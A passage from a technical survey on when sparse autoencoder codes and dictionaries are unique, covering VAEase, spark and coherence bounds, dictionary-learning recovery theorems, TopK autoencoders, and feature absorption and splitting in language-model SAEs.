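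An ordinary SAE can learn this code even with a linear decoder. Suppose all the training examples have length 1 and no two have an inner product above 0.9. Let coordinate i be 20 · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.95), where xᵢ is the i-th example. This equals 1 for example i and 0 for all the others, so a dictionary with the examples as its atoms reconstructs them exactly. An L1 penalty doesn't rule out this code. When the atoms have length 1, the triangle inequality implies that any exact code for an input of length 1 has an L1 norm of at least 1, and this code achieves that minimum.

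The problem appears on new data, where an input's coordinates and reconstruction are all zero if its inner product with every stored example is below 0.95. A narrow code also prevents a linear decoder from storing every example exactly, because there are far fewer atoms than examples. But the code can still have a separate atom for each common combination, as in the nine-atom dictionary of coloured shapes.

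A flexible decoder doesn't need the extra coordinates, because each example can have its own value on a single coordinate, as in the previous section. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that a VAE with enough decoder capacity can do this for any finite training set. An L0 of 1 on the training data could therefore mean that each example has its own coordinate, that the examples are numbered arbitrarily along one coordinate, or that the data really are one-dimensional.

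### What VAEase recovers

Lu and colleagues looked for a deep sparse autoencoder that matches the structure of data lying on several manifolds, which are smooth surfaces of any dimension. Ideally, the number of active coordinates for each input would equal the dimension of its manifold. An ordinary VAE has difficulty achieving this because its unneeded coordinates contain standard normal noise. A linear decoder can block the noise in a coordinate only by setting that coordinate's weights to zero, which switches it off for every input.

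Their method, VAEase, multiplies each noisy coordinate by 1 − σⱼ(x) before decoding, where σⱼ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise that the encoder assigns to coordinate j. For an unneeded coordinate, σⱼ(x) is close to 1, so the decoder receives a value close to 0. For a needed coordinate, σⱼ(x) is close to 0 and the value passes almost unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, a value of 2 becomes 1.98. A coordinate can then be active for one input and inactive for another. The method adds no parameters to the VAE and has no sparsity weight to tune.

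The main theorem assumes that each manifold is a smooth deformation of a flat space, which excludes circles, and that the latent space has at least as many coordinates as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions. The encoder and decoder must also satisfy Lipschitz bounds. As the model's assumed variance for reconstruction errors, γ, goes to zero, the reconstruction error at any global minimum of the loss also goes to zero. For all but a vanishing share of inputs, the number of active coordinates equals the dimension of the manifold containing the input.

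The theorem works because each active coordinate adds about ½log(1/γ) to the loss, or 4.6 when γ is 0.0001. With one coordinate too few, some reconstruction error remains, and the loss divides that error by γ. Using too many or too few coordinates therefore adds an amount to the loss that grows without bound as γ shrinks. An ordinary VAE has no such guarantee. Lu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the data lie on a line and one point on that line has positive probability.

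The theorem recovers the manifolds' dimensions and the manifolds themselves, in the sense that the decoder reproduces their points, but not the coordinates on them. The proof builds a solution from any suitable coordinates on each manifold, and the part of the loss that grows as γ shrinks depends only on the dimensions. Rotating the codes inside a disc, for example, leaves that part unchanged. The bounded remainder might be smaller for some coordinates than others, as happens with diagonal noise in an ordinary VAE, but the theorem does not determine which.

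The theorem also does not guarantee that the supports identify the manifolds. It fixes only the number of active coordinates, so two manifolds of the same dimension could use the same coordinates. The solution in the proof requires every manifold to pass through the origin, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

Lu and colleagues also prove that, for a single data point, VAEase has one minimum up to changes of sign, whereas a comparable SAE can have 2ᵈ minima in d dimensions. The proof assumes that the decoder's directions are fixed in advance and only their scales are learned, so it concerns how easily the model trains rather than which axes it learns.

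The experiments tested the dimension counts on three flat four-dimensional subspaces and on four curved manifolds with dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10. The count for each manifold was the number of coordinates that stood out as active after averaging each coordinate's size (or, for the VAEs, its noise level) over new test points. All the models reconstructed the data almost perfectly.

| Model | Flat subspaces | Curved manifolds |
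|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| SAE with TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |

VAEase came within one of the true dimension every time. The TopK result on the flat subspaces is the most informative about uniqueness. Lu and colleagues set k to the correct value of 4, so each input had at most four active coordinates, but which coordinates were active changed from point to point within the same subspace. The correct L0 for each input therefore didn't produce a consistent support.

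On activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase used 22.5 active coordinates on average, with a reconstruction error of 39.5. TopK used 30 with an error of 45.1, and the L1 penalty used 38.2 with an error of 46.2. VAEase was clearly better on both measures, but the codes had only 300 coordinates for 512-dimensional activations, so the comparison doesn't cover the overcomplete dictionaries that interpretability researchers usually train.

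The image results were closer. On MNIST digits, VAEase used 16.2 coordinates and TopK used 16.0, with errors of 9.71 and 10.1. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, VAEase used fewer coordinates (12.4 against 15), but its error was slightly higher (8.39 against 8.11).

The true dimension of real image data is unknown, so Lu and colleagues also generated artificial digits with a network that takes 16 random numbers as input. This data can have at most 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.93, while two methods based on diffusion models estimated about 106 and 170.

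The set of active coordinates also carried some information about an image's class, although training used no labels. Two Fashion-MNIST images from the same class differed in 0.68 active coordinates on average, compared with 2.11 for images from different classes. For MNIST digits, the averages were closer, at 0.31 and 0.49. These comparisons cover only which coordinates are active, not whether two training runs would assign them the same values.

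## When a linear decoder makes the sparse code unique

A linear decoder cannot undo the nonlinear distortions of the code that a flexible decoder can. If two codes for an input use the same linearly independent atoms, their values must agree, because only one combination of those atoms gives each point. The choice of atoms for an input can still vary, and so can the atoms themselves. Sparse coding takes the dictionary D as known and solves for the codes. Dictionary learning, which includes training an SAE, solves for both and so needs stronger assumptions.

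### The spark of a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but the third is a combination of the other two. If x = Dz and z has fewer than spark(D)/2 non-zero coordinates, then z is the unique sparsest code for x.

- Suppose another code z′ also gives x and has no more non-zero coordinates than z.
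- Then D(z − z′) = x − x = 0, and z − z′ has fewer than spark(D) non-zero coordinates, because it can be non-zero only where z or z′ is.
- If z − z′ were not zero, the atoms at its non-zero coordinates would form a dependent set smaller than the spark, which is impossible. So z′ = z.

With these three atoms, the theorem covers codes with one active atom, such as (0, 0, 5) for the point (3, 4).

Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. Atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution reach this maximum with probability one. The Gemma-2-2B activations in the first section have 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary for them could guarantee uniqueness for up to 1,152 active atoms.

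A single pair of opposite atoms is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. If d and −d are both in the dictionary, they sum to zero, so the spark is 2 and the theorem doesn't cover even codes with one active atom. For example, the point 2d has the codes "2 on d" and "−2 on −d". An SAE that forbids negative coordinates excludes the second code, but the theorem allows coordinates of either sign.

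### Six codes for one point

The four atoms e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), p = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and q = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 all have length 1, and their spark is again 3. The point (2, 1) isn't a multiple of any atom, so it needs at least two, and any pair of atoms can represent it.

| Active atoms | Coefficients | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| e₁ and p | 1 and 1.414 | 2.414 |
| e₁ and q | 3 and −1.414 | 4.414 |
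| e₂ and p | −1 and 2.828 | 3.828 |
| e₂ and q | 3 and 2.828 | 5.828 |
| p and q | 2.121 and 0.707 | 2.828 |

All six codes have an L0 of 2, so L0 doesn't distinguish them. Forbidding negative coefficients leaves four. The code that uses e₁ and p has the lowest L1 norm, even if the process that made the data added 2e₁ and e₂. In that case, minimizing L1 replaces e₂ with the wrong atom, p, and halves the coefficient of e₁. If a point is made from one atom, minimizing L1 recovers the right code. For example, 2p has only one code with a single active atom, and that code has an L1 norm of 2, compared with 2.83 for the code that uses e₁ and e₂.

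### The coherence bound

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it requires searching through sets of atoms. Coherence is much easier to compute. For atoms of length 1, the coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms.

Let h be any non-zero vector with Dh = 0. The inner product of Dh with atom i is hᵢ plus the other coordinates of h, each multiplied by a number no larger than μ in size. This total is zero, so |hᵢ| ≤ μ(‖h‖₁ − |hᵢ|), which rearranges to

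|hᵢ| ≤ ‖h‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ).

Two results follow.

- If h has s non-zero coordinates, adding up the inequality over them gives s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms is the unique sparsest one.
- The same code also has the smallest L1 norm. Any other code for x is z + h for some such h. The coordinates in the support of z hold less than half of ‖h‖₁, so moving to z + h adds more to the L1 norm outside the support than it can remove inside.

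In the plane example, μ = 0.707 and the bound is 1.207, so it guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) attributes the uniqueness result to Donoho and Elad but prints the condition as k ≤ 1 + 1/μ, without the factor of one half. That version would also guarantee uniqueness for two active atoms here, which the six codes for (2, 1) contradict.

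The coherence bound is too strict for SAEs trained on language models. Any m unit-length atoms in n dimensions have a coherence of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), a standard result called the Welch bound. For 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, that minimum is about 0.0205, so the coherence bound covers at most 24 active atoms for any arrangement of the atoms, while Korznikov and colleagues used between 80 and 320.

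### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property covers more active atoms and also allows for reconstruction error. A dictionary has the property at sparsity s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero coordinates. The decoder then roughly preserves the length of every such code. Two codes with k active atoms each differ in at most 2k coordinates. If the property holds at s = 2k with δ below 1, two different codes of this kind can't decode to the same point.

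If both codes instead reconstruct x only to within ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. With δ = 0.19 and ε = 0.09, this bound is 0.2. The spark alone doesn't give such a bound. Two atoms separated by one degree are linearly independent, but swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction by less than 0.02 while moving the code by 1.41.

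Random dictionaries have the property with high probability when n is at least Ck log(m/k) for some constant C. A trained dictionary isn't random, and checking it directly would mean examining every set of 2k atoms, about 10⁴⁹⁴ sets for 73,728 atoms and k = 80. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition that covers only the combinations of supports found in the data.

### Learning the dictionary and the codes together

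When the dictionary is also unknown, the best possible result is uniqueness up to the order and scale of the atoms, where the scale may be negative.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved such a result in 2006. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, describe it as the most general one before their own. The 2006 result assumes that any two different codes with k active atoms decode to different points, meaning that the dictionary's spark is above 2k. Every possible support of k atoms must occur in at least k + 1 samples, and the codes must be in general position, with no accidental linear dependence. The result is global, so it covers alternative dictionaries no matter how much they differ from the original. However, the alternative dictionary and its codes must satisfy the same assumptions, which can't be guaranteed for an arbitrary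 trained model.

Hillar and Sommer assume only that the alternative dictionary has the same number of atoms, uses at most k of them per sample, and reconstructs the data perfectly. To see how the argument works, take k = 1 and suppose the data include each of the m original atoms as a sample.

- The rival reconstructs each sample with one of its own atoms, so each original atom is a multiple of some rival atom.
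- Two original atoms can't be multiples of the same rival atom, because they would then be parallel, and the spark condition forbids that.
- Both dictionaries have m atoms, so the matching is one-to-one, and the dictionaries agree up to order and scale.

For k = 2, the samples that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. With enough samples per plane, at least two linearly independent samples from each plane must share a support in the alternative code, so some pair of its atoms spans the same plane. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of atom 1. The general proof intersects subspaces in the same way until only lines remain.

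The number of samples that suffices depends on whether the guarantee covers every dictionary or just one. For T possible supports, Hillar and Sommer construct a single set of kT² codes that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. For one given dictionary, k + 1 random codes per support, or (k + 1)T in all, are enough with probability one. With 16 atoms and three active at a time, T is 560, and the two counts are 940,800 and 2,240. With 73,728 atoms and 80 active, even the smaller count exceeds 10²⁷². These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that experiments succeed with much less data. Their proofs assume exact reconstruction, and they left noisy versions for future work.

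An experiment they describe shows that a recovered code can capture structure in the data even when its atoms look meaningless, so inspecting the atoms is not a reliable way to judge it. The researchers used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half their dimensions, and the atoms learnt from the compressed data looked like noise. But when they correlated the codes with the original patches, they obtained the familiar localised, oriented patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images.

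### Local guarantees

Gribonval and Schnass (2010) studied the L1 penalty instead of an exact limit on L0. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, describes their result as a set of local optimality conditions for a complete dictionary, which has as many atoms as dimensions. The result requires no assumption about how the data arose. If the conditions hold, any small change to the atoms raises the total L1 norm. Fixing the atoms' length at 1 leaves only their order and signs free. Because the conditions are local, a better dictionary may exist further away.

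We can work out such a condition for the atoms e₁ and e₂. If we tilt e₁ by a small angle θ towards e₂, an input with the code (a, b) gets approximately the code (a, b − θa). Its L1 norm rises by |θa| if b is zero, and changes by −θa if b is positive or +θa if b is negative. Any small tilt therefore raises the total L1 norm if the sum of |a| over inputs that use e₁ alone exceeds the absolute value of the sum of a · sign(b) over inputs that use both atoms. The condition for tilting e₂ is the same with the roles of the atoms swapped.

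The four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2) and (2, −2) meet both conditions. For e₁, the first sum is 1 and the second is 2 − 2 = 0. The atoms e₁ and e₂ are therefore a local minimum, with a total L1 norm of 10. But the atoms p and q reconstruct the same points with a lower total, 8.49. A training run will converge to whichever of the two pairs it starts near.

Dorrell derives a similar condition for overcomplete dictionaries with non-negative codes. Two features satisfy it at any angle between their atoms if they vary independently and are often off, but they fail it if they are never off together and their atoms point in similar directions. He also shows that with N data points and at least N(N + 1)/2 atoms, we can rewrite the problem so that every local minimum is global. For 1,000 data points, that requires at least 500,500 atoms.

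### The k-sparse autoencoder

The theorems so far concern the best code, however someone finds it. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) points out that sparse coding can choose each input's code separately, while an autoencoder has to compute all of them with one function. Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, the origin of TopK, makes that function very simple. With a dictionary D, each training step runs as follows:

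1. Compute Dᵀx + b, the inner product of the input with each atom plus a bias.
2. Keep the k largest coordinates and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input as Dz + b′.
4. Measure the squared error and adjust the weights through the k active coordinates only.

The encoder and decoder share the matrix D (tied weights). Makhzani and Frey found that keeping somewhat more than k coordinates after training gave slightly better features for classification.

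They derived the method from iterative thresholding with inversion, an algorithm for finding sparse codes with a known dictionary. Starting from z = 0, the algorithm picks the k largest coordinates of z + Dᵀ(x − Dz), finds the best coefficients for those atoms by least squares, and repeats. For (2, 1) and the four atoms in the plane, the inner products with e₁, e₂, p and q are 2, 1, 2.12 and 0.71. With k = 2, the algorithm picks e₁ and p. Least squares gives them coefficients of 1 and 1.41, which reproduce the point exactly, so the algorithm stops. This code is wrong if the data came from 2e₁ + e₂.

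The k-sparse autoencoder performs only the first selection and replaces the least-squares step with a small gradient step that also updates the dictionary. Without a bias, it would first reconstruct (2, 1) as 2e₁ + 2.12p = (3.5, 1.5), and training would have to reduce the difference between the two.

Makhzani and Frey prove that a single selection finds the correct support if

kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max),

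where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest active coordinates, all positive. Interference from the other atoms changes each inner product by at most kμz_max. Inner products for active atoms are therefore at least z_min − kμz_max, and those for inactive atoms are at most kμz_max. Under the condition, the first number is at least as large as the second. For the Gemma dictionary, with μ at its minimum of 0.0205, this allows 24 active atoms if their coordinates are all equal, and only two if the largest is ten times the smallest.

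They go on to argue that if training reaches zero error, the dictionary must be incoherent enough. This is the converse of the theorem, and the theorem doesn't imply it. For example, two atoms with an inner product of 0.9 violate the condition even for k = 1, but a k-sparse autoencoder still perfectly reconstructs data made from either atom alone, since each atom's inner product with itself is 1.

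*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a general version of this gap between simple encoders and optimisation. To recover every combination of *k* active features, a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in *k*, whereas sparse optimisation can succeed with a number linear in *k* up to a logarithmic factor. An SAE's encoder may therefore fail to find the sparse codes even when the dictionary gives every input a unique one.

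The reported experiments measured how well a simple classifier performed on the learned features. On MNIST digits with 1,000 coordinates, the error rate was 1.54% for k = 40, 1.35% for k = 25 and 2.10% for k = 10. A denoising autoencoder, trained to restore corrupted inputs, reached 1.95%, and the raw pixels gave 7.20%. On NORB, a set of toy photographs, the best setting was k = 150 out of 4,000 coordinates, which gave an error rate of 8.6%, compared with 9.5% for the denoising autoencoder. These were strong results in 2013, but classification accuracy doesn't show whether the atoms match the process that generated the images.

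At k = 100, the learnt MNIST atoms were small local fragments. At k = 40 they were longer strokes, and at k = 10 they covered so much of the digit that they no longer divided it into parts. The learnt dictionary therefore depends on k, and reconstruction alone isn't enough to choose the right value.

Small values of k also caused a training problem. In the first passes through the data, the autoencoder assigned single coordinates to groups of similar images, and the other coordinates received no further updates. Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting with k = 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

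### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. If two SAEs have exactly k active atoms, zero reconstruction error on sufficiently varied data, and dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition, their dictionaries agree up to order and scale. They argue that training encourages all three conditions. For the spark condition, they rely on a round-trip property, which requires that decoding any code with k active atoms and encoding the result returns the same code.

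Zero error on the data guarantees this property only for the codes that the encoder uses. For example, a TopK SAE with the four atoms in the plane and k = 2 can reconstruct (2, 1) from e₁ and p. Decoding that code and encoding the result gives the same code back. The code that uses e₁ and e₂ decodes to the same point, so encoding the result gives the code for e₁ and p instead. The spark condition therefore remains an assumption about the trained dictionary.

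Their synthetic test satisfied the assumptions well. It had 16 random atoms in eight dimensions, with three atoms active in each of 50,000 samples, and the SAEs had the correct width. The average absolute cosine similarity between matched pairs of learnt and true atoms was 0.97 for a TopK SAE with the correct k and 0.63 for a standard SAE.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs with tied weights and no bias or sparsity penalty. It assumes that the activations are linear combinations of independent non-negative features, each of which is zero with probability S. It proves that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error as S approaches 1, provided no two true atoms have a positive inner product. When S is close to 1, almost every non-zero input has a single active feature. The inner product of such an input with that feature's atom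 is the feature's value. Its inner products with all the other atoms are zero or negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the code equals the true feature values.

This argument fails as soon as several features are active. Cui and colleagues give an example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and feature values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature was the strongest, but the SAE gives it a lower value than the first, and it gives the third a value of 0. A better encoder would not help, because feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation.

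They also prove that the true dictionary is the only minimiser when the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features. But this uniqueness depends on inputs with more than one active feature, which become vanishingly rare as S approaches 1. Take three atoms w₁, w₂ and w₃ in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. An SAE with the atoms −√2w₁, −√2w₂ and −√2w₃ encodes w₁ as (0, 0.71, 0.71) and decodes it as −(w₂ + w₃) = w₁. It perfectly reconstructs every input with one active feature, although each feature activates two coordinates and each coordinate is active for two features. The true atoms do better on inputs with two active features. When both features equal 1, the squared error is 0.25 with the true atoms and 1 with the false ones. A rule that allows only one active coordinate would exclude the false solution directly.

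*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) allows the encoder and decoder to have different weights and replaces the loss with an approximation that counts only inputs with one active feature. This approximate loss is zero exactly when encoding and then decoding each true atom returns that atom. The false solution above meets this condition, and Tang and colleagues also found SAEs with almost no loss whose atoms matched none of the true ones. Dorrell summarises their result as showing that only true recovery minimises the approximate loss, but this summary contradicts the paper's theorem.

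Their bound on the approximation error is C(n(1 − S))², where n is now the number of features and C is the largest squared error on any input. They state it for 1 − S ≤ 1/n, which means at most one active feature on average. At 1 − S = 1/n, the bound is uninformative because it equals C, which the loss can't exceed anyway. With an average of 0.1 active features, the bound falls to 0.01C.

Even when the true atoms minimise the loss, training may stop elsewhere. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the features are e₁ and e₂, one coordinate responds equally to both, and the other never activates. The decoder returns (½, ½) for either feature. This is a partial minimum, because neither changing the decoder alone nor slightly changing the encoder alone can reduce the error. Tang and colleagues prove that such minima exist for every way of dividing the features into groups that share a coordinate,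 provided the encoder can produce that grouping. This is one explanation for why resetting inactive coordinates during training helped in their test on a Llama model.

### Whether network activations fit the assumptions

The assumption of about one active feature per input is hard to defend for language models. A word in a French contract has a language, a topic and a grammatical role, and a network that represents these as separate features would activate several at once. Reconstruction results also suggest that several features are active. If most activations had only one, a TopK SAE with k = 1 and enough atoms would reconstruct them well, but in practice SAEs use dozens or hundreds of active atoms and still leave some error.

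The assumption about angles conflicts with large dictionaries, because at most 2d non-zero vectors in d dimensions can have no positive inner products between them. That limit is 4,608 for the Gemma activations. The synthetic experiment by Cui and colleagues had 200 features in 20 dimensions, so at most 40 of them could have satisfied the condition. Adding a bias to the encoder can relax this condition. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) shows that an encoder finds the right support with high probability if its weights are already close to the true atoms and the smallest active value exceeds the interference and noise by enough for a threshold to separate them. For example, if every active value is 1 and interference never exceeds 0.3, a bias of −0.5 keeps the active coordinates and removes the others.

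Hillar and Sommer's theorem is more realistic in allowing many active features and positive inner products. Its requirement of varied supports is less realistic, because some features exclude each other and others occur only together with a more general one. It also assumes exact reconstruction and the correct number of atoms, which nobody knows for a real network.

In synthetic tests, SAEs can recover atoms even when the codes are less sparse than the strictest theorems require. Tang and colleagues generated data from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten active at a time, which is ten times the maximum their approximation allows. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features to within a cosine similarity of 0.95, but a ReLU SAE recovered none. In a more crowded test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 32 directions per dimension, SAEs could explain 71% of the variance while recovering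 only 9% of the true directions. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of crowding, but language-model SAEs with 32 atoms per dimension are much closer to the second.

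## When the sparsest code differs from the code that generated the data

The recovery theorems need varied data. If one feature is never active without another, a sparsity penalty can have a single best code that differs from the code that generated the data. Better training can't fix this, because the wrong code has the lowest loss.

### A parent feature and a child feature

Suppose a network represents "dog" by a unit vector p and "labrador" by a perpendicular unit vector c. Dogs appear in 30% of inputs and labradors in 10%. Every labrador is a dog, so an input about a labrador has the activation p + c, and an input about any other dog has the activation p. "Dog" is the parent feature and "labrador" is its child.

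The true code (a, b) gives the strengths of the parent and the child, so x = ap + bc. If we replace the child's atom c with m = (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1, then a labrador input p + c equals √2m and needs only one active coordinate.

| Input | Share of inputs | True code | Merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 70% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Other dog | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Labrador | 10% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
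| Mean L0 | | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mean L1 | | 0.4 | 0.341 |

Both codes reconstruct every input exactly. The merged code is a linear relabelling of the true one,

h(a, b) = (a − b, √2b),

and the new dictionary undoes it, because (a − b)p + √2b·m = ap − bp + bp + bc = x. A standard SAE encoder can compute the new code with one matrix multiplication, since a − b is the inner product of x with p − c, and √2b is its inner product with √2c.

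The L1 norm of an exact code is at least the length of the point it reconstructs, with equality only if every active atom is parallel to the point. The merged code reaches this minimum on every input. Any other dictionary that reaches it must also have one atom along p and one along p + c, so with two atoms the code with the lowest L1 norm is unique up to order. This code is still wrong, because its first coordinate means "dog, but not labrador" and stays off for a third of all dogs.

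Merging lowers L0 only when the parent and child have equal strengths. The input 2p + c has the merged code (1, 1.41), which still has two active coordinates. But its L1 norm falls from 3 to 2.41, and merging lowers L1 whenever the child is no stronger than the parent. Under TopK, when merging lowers L0, it frees one of the k active coordinates for another feature.

The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict either. If coordinates can be negative and the strengths stay equal, tilting the child's atom towards the parent's lowers the total L1 norm whenever the child appears with its parent more often than alone. This follows from the local condition for two perpendicular atoms.

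### Absorption and splitting in trained SAEs

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this effect feature absorption, because the child's atom absorbs the parent's direction. They first produced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four coordinates. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one, the SAE learnt the merged atom, and the common feature's coordinate switched off whenever the rarer feature was active. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

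To look for absorption in language models, they needed a feature whose correct value is known for every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read this letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with coordinates from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. In one SAE with about 16,000 atoms, coordinate 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), was 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it.

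Coordinate 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for 6510. But 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as 6510 was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other coordinate did. This effect vanished when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the atom before setting the coordinate to zero. This shows that the absorbed direction was present and that the model used it.

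To count how often this happened, they took words that the probe classified correctly but the SAE's first-letter coordinates missed. They recorded an absorption if one other coordinate dominated the effect on spelling and its atom pointed slightly along the probe's direction. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including L1-penalized and TopK SAEs on smaller models. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several coordinates share the absorbed direction or the main coordinate is only weakened.

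In feature splitting, a broad feature in a narrow SAE becomes several narrower features in a wider one. One of the Gemma SAEs had separate coordinates for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them, and the distinction is sometimes useful. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad coordinate still looks right in most of the examples a researcher would inspect.

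First letters are a convenient test but may not be typical. The hierarchy of words and first letters is unusually strict, because each word determines its first letter and almost every common word can have its own coordinate.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The local condition that Dorrell derives for overcomplete dictionaries, mentioned in the previous section, explains absorption and splitting together. It applies to ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, non-negative codes, atoms of length 1 and a bias, and it leaves out the limits of the encoder. Write zⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for coordinate j on input i, z̄ⱼ for its average over all inputs, and θ_dj for the angle between atoms d and j. At any local minimum, every feature d must satisfy

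(1 − cos θ_dj)ⱼ ∈ conv{ (zⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾/z̄ⱼ)ⱼ : z_d⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 }.

The left side is a list with one number for each feature j. The right side is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the scaled codes for inputs on which feature d is off. So the other features must vary enough while d is off. For a single pair of features d and j, 1 − cos θ_dj must lie between the smallest and largest values of zⱼ/z̄ⱼ on those inputs.

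The true dog and labrador code fails this test because its atoms are perpendicular, which makes the left side 1, but "labrador" is always 0 when "dog" is off. It would pass only if the angle between the atoms were zero, which would make them identical. The merged code passes, with atoms 45 degrees apart and a left side of 0.29. Its labrador coordinate ranges from 0 to 10 times its average while "other dog" is off, and "other dog" ranges from 0 to 5 times its average while the labrador coordinate is off.

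Merging works because it turns a parent and child into two features that are never active together. Dorrell proves that such mutually exclusive features are stable with perpendicular atoms if all of them are sometimes off at once, and with atoms at any angles if, for each feature, the others are together active on at most half of the inputs. Splitting "dog" into a separate feature for each breed also produces mutually exclusive features. Absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "any other dog".

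Second, a dictionary too narrow to include a child feature also distorts the parent. If an SAE has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the best "dog" atom includes some of the labrador direction. In the example, with only one atom and no bias or penalty, the atom with the smallest squared error is tilted 22.5 degrees from p towards c.

Dorrell tested the first condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 activations from web text. Among about 3,700 features, each active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated it. The same SAE produced violations on data unlike its training data. It had none on activations from layer 8, where it was trained, but 22 on those from layer 6 and 146 on those from layer 4. On Python code, a feature for stray spaces was active whenever a second feature was. On web text, that second feature responds to islands and beaches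 and the two are never active together, so the hierarchy came from applying the SAE to unfamiliar data.

These results fit the theory, but passing the pairwise test is weak evidence that a code is optimal. A pair can pass because of a single token on which the child is active without its parent. If a labrador feature appeared without "dog" on one input in a million, the true code would pass, even though tilting the child's atom towards p would still lower the loss. Dorrell describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and tested larger sets of features only for the 25 that came closest to failing.

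A similar argument explains why one factor can get two coordinates. Suppose a network encodes a quantity along a single line, and the quantity is at its minimum on fewer than half the inputs. Dorrell shows that, when the penalty is small, the best non-negative code splits the quantity into two opposite atoms, one for values above a central point and one for values below. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half the inputs, one atom is enough. This matches a 2025 report by Sun and colleagues that the frequently active features of Gemma 2 SAEs tend to come in opposite pairs, and that the pairs disappear if coordinates can be negative.

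### Why wider dictionaries keep splitting

Independence was enough for the SAE to recover the features in the experiment with four coordinates only because the SAE had no spare atoms. As with the coloured shapes, a wider dictionary can lower the penalty by giving combinations of independent features their own atoms.

Dorrell describes the extreme case, in which a dictionary has one atom for each data point and reaches the lowest possible loss. Fewer atoms can be enough, because points on the same ray from the bias can share an atom, and points within a distance λ of the bias need none, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the penalty is small, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In the dog example, 70% of the activations are at 0, so the median is 0. The remaining activations lie on two rays, along p and p + c, so the merged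 code is the best code at any width.

This limit requires far more atoms than anyone trains, but it shows the direction in which the loss pushes. An SAE's width determines how finely it divides the data, and the loss does not favour stopping at the network's features at any width.

### Comparing SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features. A canonical set of features would be complete, with none missing, and atomic, with none that can be broken into smaller ones. The researchers tested each property separately.

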